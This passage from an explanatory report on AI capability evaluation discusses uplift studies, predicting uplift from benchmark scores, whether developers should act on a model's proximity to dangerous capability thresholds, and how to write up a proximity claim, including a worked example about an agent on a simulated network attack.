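The figures are hard to trust because there is little data on harm that AI has caused, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this makes such models difficult to validate. They rely on expert estimates with a range around each number, and also explore using language models as estimators because few people know both AI and the relevant field. Multiplying stages also brings back the problem of routes the evaluator didn't think of.

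### Predicting how much a model helps people

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, focus on the person using the model. They propose comparing people who work alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people who work with the model. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

If 5% of novices complete a task without AI and 25% complete it with AI, U is 5. If nobody completes it without AI but some do with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a sign that the model gives people a new capability and needs the closest scrutiny.

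They consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they want studies large enough to detect an important effect at least 95% of the time. By a standard calculation, distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 25% one this reliably takes about 80 people in each group. Distinguishing 1% from 5%, which is the same ratio, takes about 470 in each group. Rarer successes require larger studies, just as they require more repeated runs of an agent.

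Such studies can take months, and a new model may come out before they finish. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

predicted U = β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + … + βₙ × scoreₙ

An evaluator would estimate the weights β from older models that have both benchmark scores and uplift studies. For a new model, the evaluator would predict uplift from the benchmark scores alone, and would run a new uplift study only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit, much like an alert threshold.

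This is still a proposal, and it would be hard to carry out. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves criticise most existing uplift studies for being too small or lacking control groups, so there is little good data for estimating the weights. An infinite U can't go into the equation. The prediction also stops rising once a model gets the maximum score on a benchmark, as Astra did on ExploitBench, even if the next model helps people more.

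The tasks in the uplift studies would also have to be harmless. Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to show first that results on one harmless task predict results on similar ones. They suggest explaining more than 25% of the variation as an example of a sufficient standard, but this could leave almost three quarters unexplained. That standard seems too low for deciding to rule out a danger.

### Whether to act on proximity

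The case against acting on proximity is serious. No published study seems to show that partial progress improves forecasts, the thresholds on individual tests come largely from expert opinion, and the link from test tasks to harm is mostly guesswork. With a margin wide enough to cover these uncertainties, every frontier model would permanently trigger an alert. A developer that can move its alert threshold afterwards might also use seemingly precise measurements to justify whatever it already wanted to do.

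But the record so far suggests that waiting for certainty would often mean acting too late. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about it. If it had started work on safeguards only after the final judgement, it would have had two days to finish them, or would have had to delay the release. In addition, most of the errors in the table above that affect attempts to rule out a capability make agents look less capable than they are.

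The disagreement is therefore mostly about which response the evidence justifies. Weak evidence is enough to justify steps that require few resources and are easy to reverse, such as testing more often, securing the model's weights or designing safeguards, but it doesn't by itself justify a long halt unless the possible harm is extreme.

Developers can also rely less on judging proximity by protecting all their strongest models from the start. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that, by November 2026, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release. The company also trained frontier models without live internet access. Such measures don't replace alert thresholds, but a missed warning does less damage when some safeguards are already in place.

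### Writing up a proximity claim

A report that an agent is, or isn't, close to a capability threshold should let readers check each step of the reasoning. The evaluator can write it as follows:

1. Name the capability threshold, the test task that stands in for it, and the sense of "close" that the claim uses.
2. Give the number of runs, the token budget, the scaffold, and how the evaluator checked for false failures and false successes.
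3. Report the end-to-end success rate with an upper bound, even if every run failed.
4. Add the partial results, such as steps completed, stage success rates or success with a hint, and state which way each is likely to err.
5. Give any forecast as a range of dates, with the trend behind it and its record on earlier models.
6. Describe what the test task leaves out, and whether each omission makes it easier or harder than the real threat.
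7. State what the developer will do now, and which further result would make it do more or less.

For Claude Opus 4.6 and AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, such a claim might read: "The agent failed all ten runs, so its success rate is probably below 26%. It completed 16 of 32 steps on average. If all steps are equally hard, it may already succeed in 14% to 22% of runs, but if it lacks a skill needed for one step, it may never succeed. Starting the agent just past the point where most runs stopped would help show which is true. Until we have run that test, we will prepare safeguards assuming that the next model may complete the attack. The network had no active defenders, so success would not show that the agent can attack a well-defended company."
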